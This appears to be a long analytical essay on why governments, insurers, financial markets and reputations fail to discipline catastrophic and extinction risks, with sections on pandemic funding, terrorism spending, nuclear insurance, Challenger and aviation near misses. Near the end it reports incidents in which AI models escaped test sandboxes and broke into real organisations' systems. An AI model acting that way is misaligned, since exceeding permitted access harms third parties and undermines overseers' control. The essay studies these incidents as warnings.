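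The US response to COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans, suggests that surviving a disaster does not reliably produce lasting prevention. Emergency spending strengthened public health agencies for a while, but *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (Sekar and DeBoth, 2026) reports that the CDC's core public health funding has been roughly flat since 2023. In 2024 Congress raised the budget of BARDA, the federal agency that develops vaccines and drugs for emergencies, but took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money that Republicans called unnecessary, Axios (2024) reported.

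The US government cut further in 2025, ending dozens of research projects on future pandemic threats because the COVID-19 emergency was over, according to EHN's *U.S. halts pandemic preparedness research despite virus threats beyond Covid*. The end of an emergency is a sensible reason to stop relief but a strange reason to stop prevention. Officials also cancelled a $590 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, a decision that former officials criticised in KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity*. The vaccine is now in a trial with up to $54.3 million from an international coalition, according to Unbreaking's *Infectious Disease Control & Prevention*.

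The national stockpile received $705 million in 2020, about $980 million in 2024 and $750 million in 2026. After inflation, it now gets less than when the pandemic began. In July 2026 the federal health agencies estimated that they needed $53.5 billion over three years to prepare properly, but would get $20 billion if funding stayed flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* (2026). They wanted BARDA's budget to rise from $1.8 billion to $13.7 billion in 2027. The president's proposal for that year would cut BARDA's funding by $395.6 million, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*.

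Americans drew different lessons from COVID-19. News Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2026) reports that the administration justified leaving the World Health Organization in January 2026 partly by saying that the organisation had mishandled the pandemic. Other members had responded to the pandemic by adopting a new pandemic agreement in May 2025. Survivors can demand change, but they may disagree about whether their government did too little or too much. Like Bechtel and Mannino's survey, the American record suggests that having survivors helps less than the theory assumes.

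### When fear costs too much

Democracies can overspend on some risks as well as neglect others. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and over the next decade the United States spent more than $1 trillion extra on domestic security, according to *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*. By 2010 the extra spending had reached $75 billion a year, a figure that Mueller and Stewart consider conservative in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*. That is about thirty times what BARDA and the stockpile together received in 2026, although COVID-19 killed more than 300 times as many Americans as the attacks did.

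Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Does the United States Spend Too Much on Homeland Security?*, compared the cost of homeland security with the damage that attacks might do. They calculated that, to justify the spending, the government would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, of the kind attempted in 2010 with a car bomb in Times Square, New York. They think officials had not weighed the costs against the benefits, but not that all of the money was wasted.

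Terrorism may attract so much money because it has visible villains and another attack could come on any day. Officials also risk very little by keeping an unnecessary checkpoint, but could be blamed for the next attack if they cut airport security. Still, Americans had lived through the attacks, so this overreaction does not show that voters exaggerate dangers they have never experienced. The 1976 influenza campaign that brought President Ford so much ridicule is a better example. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people before stopping because of reports of a paralysing side effect.

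Mueller and Stewart accuse officials of focusing on the worst case and forgetting how unlikely it is. But even an unlikely worst case can account for most of the expected loss. If a nuclear attack on a city would cost $5 trillion, spending $75 billion a year to prevent one is worthwhile only if it lowers the annual probability by at least 1.5 percentage points, which is implausible unless the probability was already very high. Posner's estimate of the cost of human extinction is $600 trillion. At that figure, the same spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the annual probability of extinction by just 1 in 8,000, a change far too small for voters to detect.

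## Can insurance and financial markets price a loss that nobody could collect?

Voters would not notice an annual risk falling by 1 in 8,000, but insurers routinely charge for differences of that size. The owner of a warehouse that has never burned still pays for fire insurance, and may pay less after fitting sprinklers. If insurers or investors could price a catastrophe this way, firms would have a reason to prevent one even if voters ignored the risk.

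### How an insurer sets a premium

An insurer estimates how often a loss will happen (its frequency) and how much it will cost (its severity), and multiplies the two. If a warehouse has a 1-in-200 chance of burning down each year and a fire costs $2 million, the average cost is $10,000 a year. The premium must also cover expenses, profit and the chance that the insurer has misjudged the risk.

This extra margin can be small if the fires are independent, meaning that one fire does not make others more likely. An insurer that covers 10,000 such warehouses expects 50 fires a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 70. But suppose the warehouses all stand in one dry valley, and the danger is a wildfire that would destroy them all. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must now be able to pay $20 billion at once. If investors want an extra 5% a year for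 putting that money at risk, they will charge $1 billion a year, ten times the average loss. Most owners would probably go without cover.

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable. Insurers still use them, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The table covers the conditions that matter most for catastrophes. One of them, a claimant who can be paid, is so obvious in ordinary insurance that it doesn't need to be stated.

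| Condition | A survivable disaster that has never happened | An unsurvivable catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past losses | None yet, though smaller accidents may help | None, and there never could be any |
| Losses that do not all come at once | Often fails | Fails completely |
| An insurer that can pay | Fails if the loss exceeds the insurer's capital, unless a government pays the rest | No insurer or government remains |
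| A claimant who can be paid | Survivors and heirs can claim | Nobody can claim |

Insurers covering terrorism and nuclear accidents have long struggled with missing records, simultaneous losses and a shortage of capital. Governments have found partial remedies for these problems, but there is no remedy when nobody is left to make a claim.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it causes, so the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Suppose a firm with $500 billion in assets runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is $10 billion a year. But victims could recover at most $500 billion, so the firm's expected liability is only $0.5 billion a year, or 5% of the expected harm. A safety programme that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion a year to society but only $0.25 billion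 to the firm. The firm would therefore have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on it.

| Size of the loss, at a risk of 0.1% a year | Expected loss to society each year | Firm's expected liability each year | Share the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | 50% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 5% |
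| Extinction, at Posner's $600 trillion | $600 billion | None | 0% |

The last row exaggerates how much extinction changes the owners' incentives. They would lose the entire $500 billion in either a $10 trillion disaster or an extinction, and extinction would also kill them. A politician likewise loses the next term whether a disaster angers the voters or kills them all.

The larger difference is that a government could reduce the problem for a $10 trillion loss by making the firm buy insurance, whereas no amount of cover would compensate anyone for extinction. Insurance would give somebody with more money than the firm a reason to monitor it, but the benefit would be limited by how much capital insurers had. Compulsory cover of $50 billion, on top of the firm's own assets, would raise the expected payment from 5% of the harm to 5.5%.

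Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that leading AI companies have other reasons to take too little care. They are racing for an enormous market, and a company that pays for safety research shares much of the benefit with its competitors. The company most willing to race ahead is also likely to be the one that underestimates the danger most. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the remedy he recommends.

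### Why a bet on extinction cannot pay

Investors sometimes spot dangers that governments miss, and they can profit by betting on them. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, explain why this doesn't work for extinction. In financial theory, the price of an asset depends on what it would pay in each possible future, how likely that future is, and how much investors would value money in it. Nobody would value money in a future without people. A ticket that pays $1 million if humanity dies out is therefore worthless, even to someone certain of extinction.

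Anyone could sell insurance against extinction for a dollar and never have to pay a claim, so its price would stay close to zero whether the annual risk was one in a billion or one in ten.

Comparing the prices of different assets does not measure the danger either. Suppose investors come to believe there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive in 2050. If nothing else changes, a government bond that pays out in 2050 and a claim on a company's profits from that year should each lose 10% of their value, so the ratio of their prices would stay the same.

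Someone who expects extinction can still gain by borrowing money today, spending it, and promising to repay it with generous interest if humanity survives. If many people did this, or stopped saving for old age, interest rates would rise.

### What interest rates might reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this idea to work out what investors expect from AI. They start from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

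*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, *g* is the expected growth in their consumption, and *σ* measures how willing they are to shift spending from one year to another. People who expect to be much richer later, or to be dead, have less reason to save, so both expectations push interest rates up.

With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. Extinction risk adds to *ρ*, so a 5% annual risk would raise the interest rate by about five percentage points. Chow and colleagues tested the effect of expected growth with inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries, and found that real rates are higher where people expect faster growth.

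In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They thought this meant either that AI was unlikely to transform the world within that time or that investors were badly underestimating how soon it would. In May 2026, rates still did not indicate an imminent explosion in growth or a large extinction risk. Investors then expected a real rate of about 2% for the five years beginning in 2031, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*.

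Interest rates are a seriously flawed warning of extinction risk. They would rise if investors expected extinction, but also if they expected a golden age. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or eight million expected deaths a year, adds only 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate, and ordinary economic policy can hide a change that small. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that one Federal Reserve governor thought fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pushing the underlying real rate strongly downwards. Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people who are unsure of their future income save more.

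Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found a pattern that is hard to reconcile with the simple theory. They studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected advanced AI sooner.

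In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome could be extinction, or such abundance that money loses its value. But AI might instead be making wealthy people richer, and they save more of what they earn. Good news about AI could also make government debt look safer. Investors seem to care about AI, but bond prices do not show what investors expect it to do.

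Even if investors knew the risk exactly, interest rates would do little to prevent extinction, because a higher rate applies to the whole economy. A careless AI laboratory would face no larger an increase than a careful one or a business unrelated to AI, so it would pay nothing extra for the danger it adds.

### Nuclear reactors

Insurers have sometimes priced disasters that had not yet happened. In the 1950s they refused to cover commercial nuclear reactors at any price the operators could afford. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started, and has since extended it to 2065. According to CSIS, each operator carries private insurance for the first part of a loss. If the loss exceeds that coverage, all the operators contribute to the next part, and the federal government backs both layers. Operators therefore have a financial reason to care about safety at one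 another's plants.

Trout argues that the insurers judged the danger well. By the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000 years. With a hundred reactors, the insurers' estimate implies one incident every four years, and the government's implies one every two centuries. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. They also inspect plants and rate their safety, and Trout gives them part of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents.

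Although the insurers had little data, they knew that a bad estimate would cost them money, and within a couple of decades they could learn from experience whose figure was better. But an insurer who badly underestimated extinction risk would never pay a claim, and nobody could ever correct the figure.

The government priced its own share of the nuclear risk badly. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government set each plant's fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed number. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

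### Estimating losses from invented attacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without this cover. Congress responded by passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which certain insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay the first part of any claims. The government pays most of the losses above a threshold and can recover some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

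Since 2016 the Treasury has also run an annual "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane loaded with fuel into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the exact coordinates of the crash and the length of the cloud outage. Each insurer then estimates its losses and how much of them the government would pay. In one scenario involving nuclear power plants, total losses came to more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

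Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors want the government to do the same for AI disasters. They expect the exercise to reveal weaknesses that officials could fix in advance. They also think that asking underwriters for numbers would calm exaggerated fears and expose neglected dangers.

An insurance premium depends on both the frequency and the severity of a loss, but in the terrorism exercise the Treasury asks mainly about severity. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding frequency. An agency would write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, and underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would publish the results and then write another story. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway.

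Some possible catastrophes have happened before, some have only been imagined, and some nobody has thought of. When someone tells a story about one in the last group, it moves into the second. Suppose underwriters give an imagined disaster a 0.5% chance per year and a cost of $200 billion. Its expected cost is $1 billion a year, and an analyst who relies only on past disasters will leave out most or all of that.

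*Dark Speculation* concedes that nobody can check such an estimate against a real disaster. The mathematics treats the underwriters' mistakes as random, so that high guesses balance low ones. That is optimistic, because underwriters who read the same reports and use the same models may all be wrong in the same direction.

Carpenter et al. (2026) accept that AI disasters could be global and could set off one another, making them much harder to describe than a single bomb. They reply that people in late 2001 also thought terrorism was uninsurable, and that a trial would be cheap. This is a good argument for trying the exercise on survivable disasters. Extinction would require a different question, because an insurer could truthfully say it expected no claims from it.

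### Insurers retreat from AI

The AI insurance market of 2025 and 2026 shows how insurers behave when they cannot estimate a risk. Most existing business policies did not mention AI, so many of them probably covered it by accident. Insurers then began to exclude it. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for exclusions. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for them that year. One of them, W. R. Berkley, proposed to reject any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because somebody accused it of using AI. Other insurers may never apply their exclusions. AIG says it has no current plans to use the one it obtained.

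Insurers' two main fears about AI are unpredictable claim sizes and thousands of claims at once. Past losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement, so insurers have little idea what a typical claim will cost. Many businesses also rely on the same few AI models, so a single fault could harm them all.

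AI developers cannot buy nearly as much insurance as they want. In October 2025, OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and already faced claims in the billions. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover their own losses. Developers also pass risk on to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

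A small market for specialist AI insurance has also appeared. Munich Re will insure an AI system against performing worse than an agreed standard, and AIUC requires its customers to pass a safety certification with quarterly tests. Specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is no more than 0.01% of the assets of the firm in the worked example.

CSIS fears that the lack of insurance will slow the adoption of AI. It recommends better incident data, licensed inspectors and a government backstop modelled on Price-Anderson. The non-profit that sponsored CSIS's paper developed the proposal for inspectors. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries will prove exaggerated. They note that existing policies already cover some AI claims, and that insurance against cyberattacks also began with tiny policies but is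 now a $16.5 billion business in the United States.

### The disappointing record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a successful business, but it may have done little for security. In 2012 the American government hoped that insurers would collect data on attacks, find out which defences worked and charge less to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this mostly didn't happen. Companies concealed many attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so old data was a poor guide. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little or nothing.

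Insurers sometimes made it harder for others to learn from an attack. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how lawyers supplied by insurers discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, to protect the customer in case somebody later used the evidence in a lawsuit.

Defenders of insurance are more hopeful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, a standard precaution. Trout adds that some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously. He argues that even crude premiums help, because a company pays more when it does more of a risky activity.

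That last argument is sound, but a premium based on size only gives an AI developer a reason to grow more slowly, not to be more careful than a rival of the same size. AI systems are probably harder to inspect than office computers, and an insurer that demands intrusive tests may lose customers to one that does not. Trout, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff agree that governments should require companies to disclose more about their risks and incidents, because insurers are unlikely to get this information on their own.

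Trout would also like AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators have done. The members would pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to inspect each other and share safety research. This might work well for moderate losses, but five AI companies together could not pay for a $10 trillion disaster either.

### Charging for the risk in advance

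A judgment-proof firm cannot pay damages after a catastrophe, but it can pay for the risk beforehand, and one way to make it do so is through the courts. Some lawyers favour strict liability, under which victims need not prove that the firm was careless, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends it for some AI harms. Strict liability makes a case easier to win but does not give the firm more money to pay damages. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposed adding punitive damages, which go beyond the harm done, when a firm causes a small accident of a kind linked to uninsurable disasters, so that it pays for the risk of catastrophe while courts still exist to enforce payment.

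In the worked example, the firm leaves an expected $9.5 billion of harm unpaid each year. If it has one small accident of the right kind each year, a court could recover the full amount by adding $9.5 billion to the damages each time. But if such accidents happen only once in a century, the court would have to add $950 billion, which the firm could not pay either. The method works only if frequent small accidents precede the large one, which may not be true of the worst dangers.

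Trout raises other objections in his 2024 paper. Such damages might be unconstitutional in the United States, and courts would have to guess at the link between a small accident and a large one. A firm might also hire good lawyers instead of good engineers if it thought they were the safer investment.

He would instead have the government charge developers a fee before each training run of a sufficiently large AI model, to cover their share of the risk. An agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. Respondents would also predict one another's answers, and would earn more for giving an answer that proved more common than people had predicted. In theory this rewards honesty if each person expects most of the others to be honest. Developers would be tempted to understate the danger, so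 the agency could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Some of the money would go back to developers for safety research.

Trout calls this insurance, with the government as insurer of last resort, but acknowledges that nobody could collect from a government after an existential catastrophe either. For extinction, the fee is therefore a tax on risk. It could still influence a developer's behaviour, because the developer would pay it now and could lower it by reducing the danger.

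If extinction is valued at Posner's $600 trillion, a developer whose work carries a 0.1% annual risk of causing it would owe a fee of $600 billion a year. That is more than all the assets of the firm in the example, so the fee would amount to a ban. At a risk of 0.001%, the fee would be $6 billion, which a large firm might manage. The scheme therefore depends on telling those two risks apart, but the survey pays experts for how their answers compare with other experts' answers. If most of them shared the same mistake, nothing in the system would reveal it.

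### Catastrophe bonds

Another proposal would raise money from investors before a disaster and keep it safe until victims needed it. Insurers already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes with catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive high annual payments. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the fund goes towards the losses, and investors lose that money.

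AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that AI developers sell such bonds. If investors expected to lose 2% of their money in an average year, they would want that 2% plus four to six times that amount for the uncertainty, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Independent assessors would rate each developer's safety, and developers with better ratings would pay less.

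Buyers of hurricane bonds like that a hurricane rarely harms their other investments. An AI disaster would probably send technology shares down at the same moment, so investors might demand even higher payments. The event that triggers a payout would also be hard to define. Waiting for a court to award damages could take years, while an automatic trigger might go off for the wrong event. A payout of $500 million would also cover only 0.005% of a $10 trillion loss.

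AI Frontiers argues that the safety ratings would make even extinction less likely. They might, but the bond's price would not reflect the risk of extinction. Investors who would lose their money only if everyone died would ask for hardly any extra payment, because they would not be alive to spend the money.

### How large a disaster can insurance discipline?

Insurance works best for AI harms that are common enough to study and small enough to pay for, such as bad advice from a chatbot. With government help, it could cover larger losses. An AI scheme modelled on Price-Anderson might combine about $500 million of private cover with an industry fund in the low tens of billions, according to an industry report that CSIS cites. That would be enough for something like the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost about $10 billion worldwide, but far too little for another COVID-19, which cost the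 United States $16 trillion by one estimate Trout cites.

As disasters get larger, insurance gradually stops working because there isn't enough money to pay the claims. This happens long before a disaster is large enough to leave no survivors. Governments would have to rely on fees or rules for disasters too large to insure. They have no other choice for extinction, since any payment has to be made beforehand.

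Insurance against smaller accidents would also make extinction less likely if the same precautions prevented both. Better containment of AI systems during testing might be one such precaution. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An insurer facing claims for such break-ins would want stronger barriers. But insurers reward whatever reduces their claims, so a developer could halve its premium by correcting its chatbot's legal and medical advice and still not make extinction any less likely.

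## Do near misses and damaged reputations give enough warning?

A company that insurers cannot discipline may still care about its reputation. If it seems reckless, it may lose customers, good engineers may refuse to work there, and legislators may stop believing its promises. Its reputation can suffer before any disaster if people learn that it came close to one. But people mostly judge organisations by results, and when disasters are rare, almost all of them have good results.

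### Careful or lucky?

Suppose a careful company has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a major disaster, and a careless one has a 1% chance. Over ten years, the careful company has a 99% chance of keeping a clean record and the careless one has a 90% chance. If a customer starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten clean years should raise their confidence that it is careful from 50% to only 52%. Meanwhile, a careless company saves ten years of safety costs and can spend the money on lower prices or faster launches, which customers notice at once.

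Carelessness can even look like skill. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, pointed out that managers learn by studying other organisations, but mainly have survivors to study. Suppose 100 firms play safe and earn $10 million each, and another 100 gamble. Half the gamblers earn $30 million each, and half lose $10 million each and close. The two strategies earn the same on average, but anyone who studies only the firms still open will conclude that gambling earns three times as much.

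Knowing about the failures does not entirely solve the problem. In an article from Stanford GSB (2004), Jerker Denrell adds that people tend to call a decision visionary if it ends well and reckless if it ends badly.

Researchers can find firms that closed and add them to the sample, but they could never do that for an unsurvivable catastrophe, whatever people should infer from their own survival. The best substitute evidence is near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not. If companies have a hundred near misses for every disaster, the careful company above should have about one near miss in ten years and the careless one about ten. That difference would usually be enough to tell them apart, if somebody counts the near misses and treats them as warnings.

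### The lucky project manager

People often see near misses as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, he had skipped a peer review and decided not to investigate a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went smoothly. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but that a lucky alignment of the sun allowed the spacecraft to keep sending data. In a third version, the alignment was unlucky and the mission failed.

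Although the manager made the same decisions in all three cases, participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and much lower after the failure.

In another of their experiments, participants controlled a simulated rover on Mars and decided whether to drive on despite a 95% chance of a severe dust storm. Driving through such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley told half the participants that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of those participants drove on, compared with 13% of the rest.

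The drivers' choice is partly defensible, since coming through earlier storms undamaged is some evidence that the true risk is lower. But participants who knew about the earlier storms still put the risk at 40% and were just more comfortable with it.

Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Both descriptions can be true of the same event, and an organisation has an obvious reason to prefer the comforting one for its own near misses.

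### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. Engineers had first found an O-ring eroded by hot gas in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any erosion, but managers accepted the damage because the shuttle had landed safely. Each later safe landing with damaged rings made the damage seem more normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

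When the gas ate a third of the way through a ring on one flight, managers even described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed because the beam was never meant to crack.

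The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold would stiffen the rings. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings and saw no clear link with temperature, since damage had occurred on warm days too. The launch went ahead at 36°F. When the commission later added the flights without damage, it found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. By leaving out the successes, NASA's managers made the opposite mistake from Denrell's, who leave out the failures.

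After the disaster and a famous public inquiry, NASA redesigned the joint, but its managers again failed to treat near misses as warnings. Insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank on most flights and sometimes hit the spacecraft, although this violated the specifications. The shuttles kept returning, and managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing another seven people.

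### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has done better. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

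The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to pass on such warnings and has since received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promises not to use a report against the person who sent it. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually also avoid a penalty for unintentionally breaking a rule. The protection does not cover crimes or actual accidents.

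The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA's analysts remove names from the reports, publish them and send out alerts, so a pilot at one airline can learn from a mistake at another.

A shuttle manager who took O-ring damage seriously would have had to delay his own flights. An analyst reading a pilot's report has no such conflict, which helps explain how NASA could learn from other people's near misses while misreading its own.

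A system like this still needs somebody to act on the warnings. After the 2025 midair collision in Washington, investigators found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The FAA had this information before the crash but had not moved the helicopter route.

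### The deaths a drug regulator is blamed for

Regulators also fear for their reputations, which can make them overcautious. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States, and Kelsey became a national hero.

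A drug regulator gets much less blame for delaying a good drug than for approving a harmful one. Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives over the next year and a 10% chance of killing 500 people. Approving it now would save a net 850 lives on average. But if the drug kills 500 people, their families will know to blame the regulator, whereas if the regulator waits, most families who lose someone will blame the disease. In 1974 the head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise the agency for approving drugs, and none that he could find for failing to approve one.

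Patients can overcome this bias if they know what they are waiting for. In October 1988 AIDS activists besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon introduced quicker procedures for drugs that treat life-threatening diseases.

The table compares these mistakes with those that a regulator of frontier AI might make.

| Regulator's mistake | Who is harmed | Who can blame the regulator? |
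|---|---|---|
| Approves a dangerous drug | Patients who take it | Patients and their families |
| Delays a good drug | Patients who go without it | Few people, unless patients organise |
| Allows an AI system that causes a survivable disaster | Victims of the disaster | Survivors |
| Holds back a safe AI system | The developer, its customers, and anyone the system would have helped | The developer and its customers, immediately |
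| Allows an AI system that causes extinction | Everyone | Nobody |

Allowing a technology that causes extinction is the same kind of mistake as approving thalidomide, since officials permit something they should have stopped. Politically, though, it is more like delaying a good drug, because no one would be left to blame the officials for the deaths. Caution would hurt some companies, which would know how much revenue they had lost and which competitor had overtaken them. It would also do harm that no one sees, as when a patient dies because an AI system did not find a cure in time. The FDA became cautious because people could see the victims of bad drugs, so its caution gives little reason to expect an AI regulator to be too careful about extinction.

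### AI companies' near misses

In 2026 AI companies had incidents that were harmful and could also serve as warnings of something worse. Anthropic lets its Claude models attack simulated networks to test whether they can break into computers. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner had connected them to the internet by mistake.

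Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some files. Staff came across them in August, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. For about seven months, the company's record had looked better than it was because nobody had checked those files, and a company that never searched at all would have looked even better.

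The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience when it tested Claude Mythos 5, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic has given both kinds of account that Tinsley and colleagues describe. It told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later walked back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since agreed that it could have handled this better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security, but also acknowledges faults in the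 models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The incidents also changed what companies did. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low", citing the break-ins. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. These responses are more encouraging than NASA's, since NASA kept launching shuttles after it found the first eroded O-ring.

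### Subpoenas for the companies that disclosed

The incidents also led to an investigation. At the end of September, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was investigating the two companies. In mid-October, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), the agency sent each company a demand more than 50 pages long for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also planned to make executives testify.

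The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so if a company advertises a precaution it does not take, the agency may be able to penalise it before anyone is hurt. The agency would then be judging the company by its actions, which is necessary when a catastrophe would leave no one to judge the outcome. But a company that makes no safety promises can't be penalised for breaking them, so the law may be hardest on the companies that promise the most.

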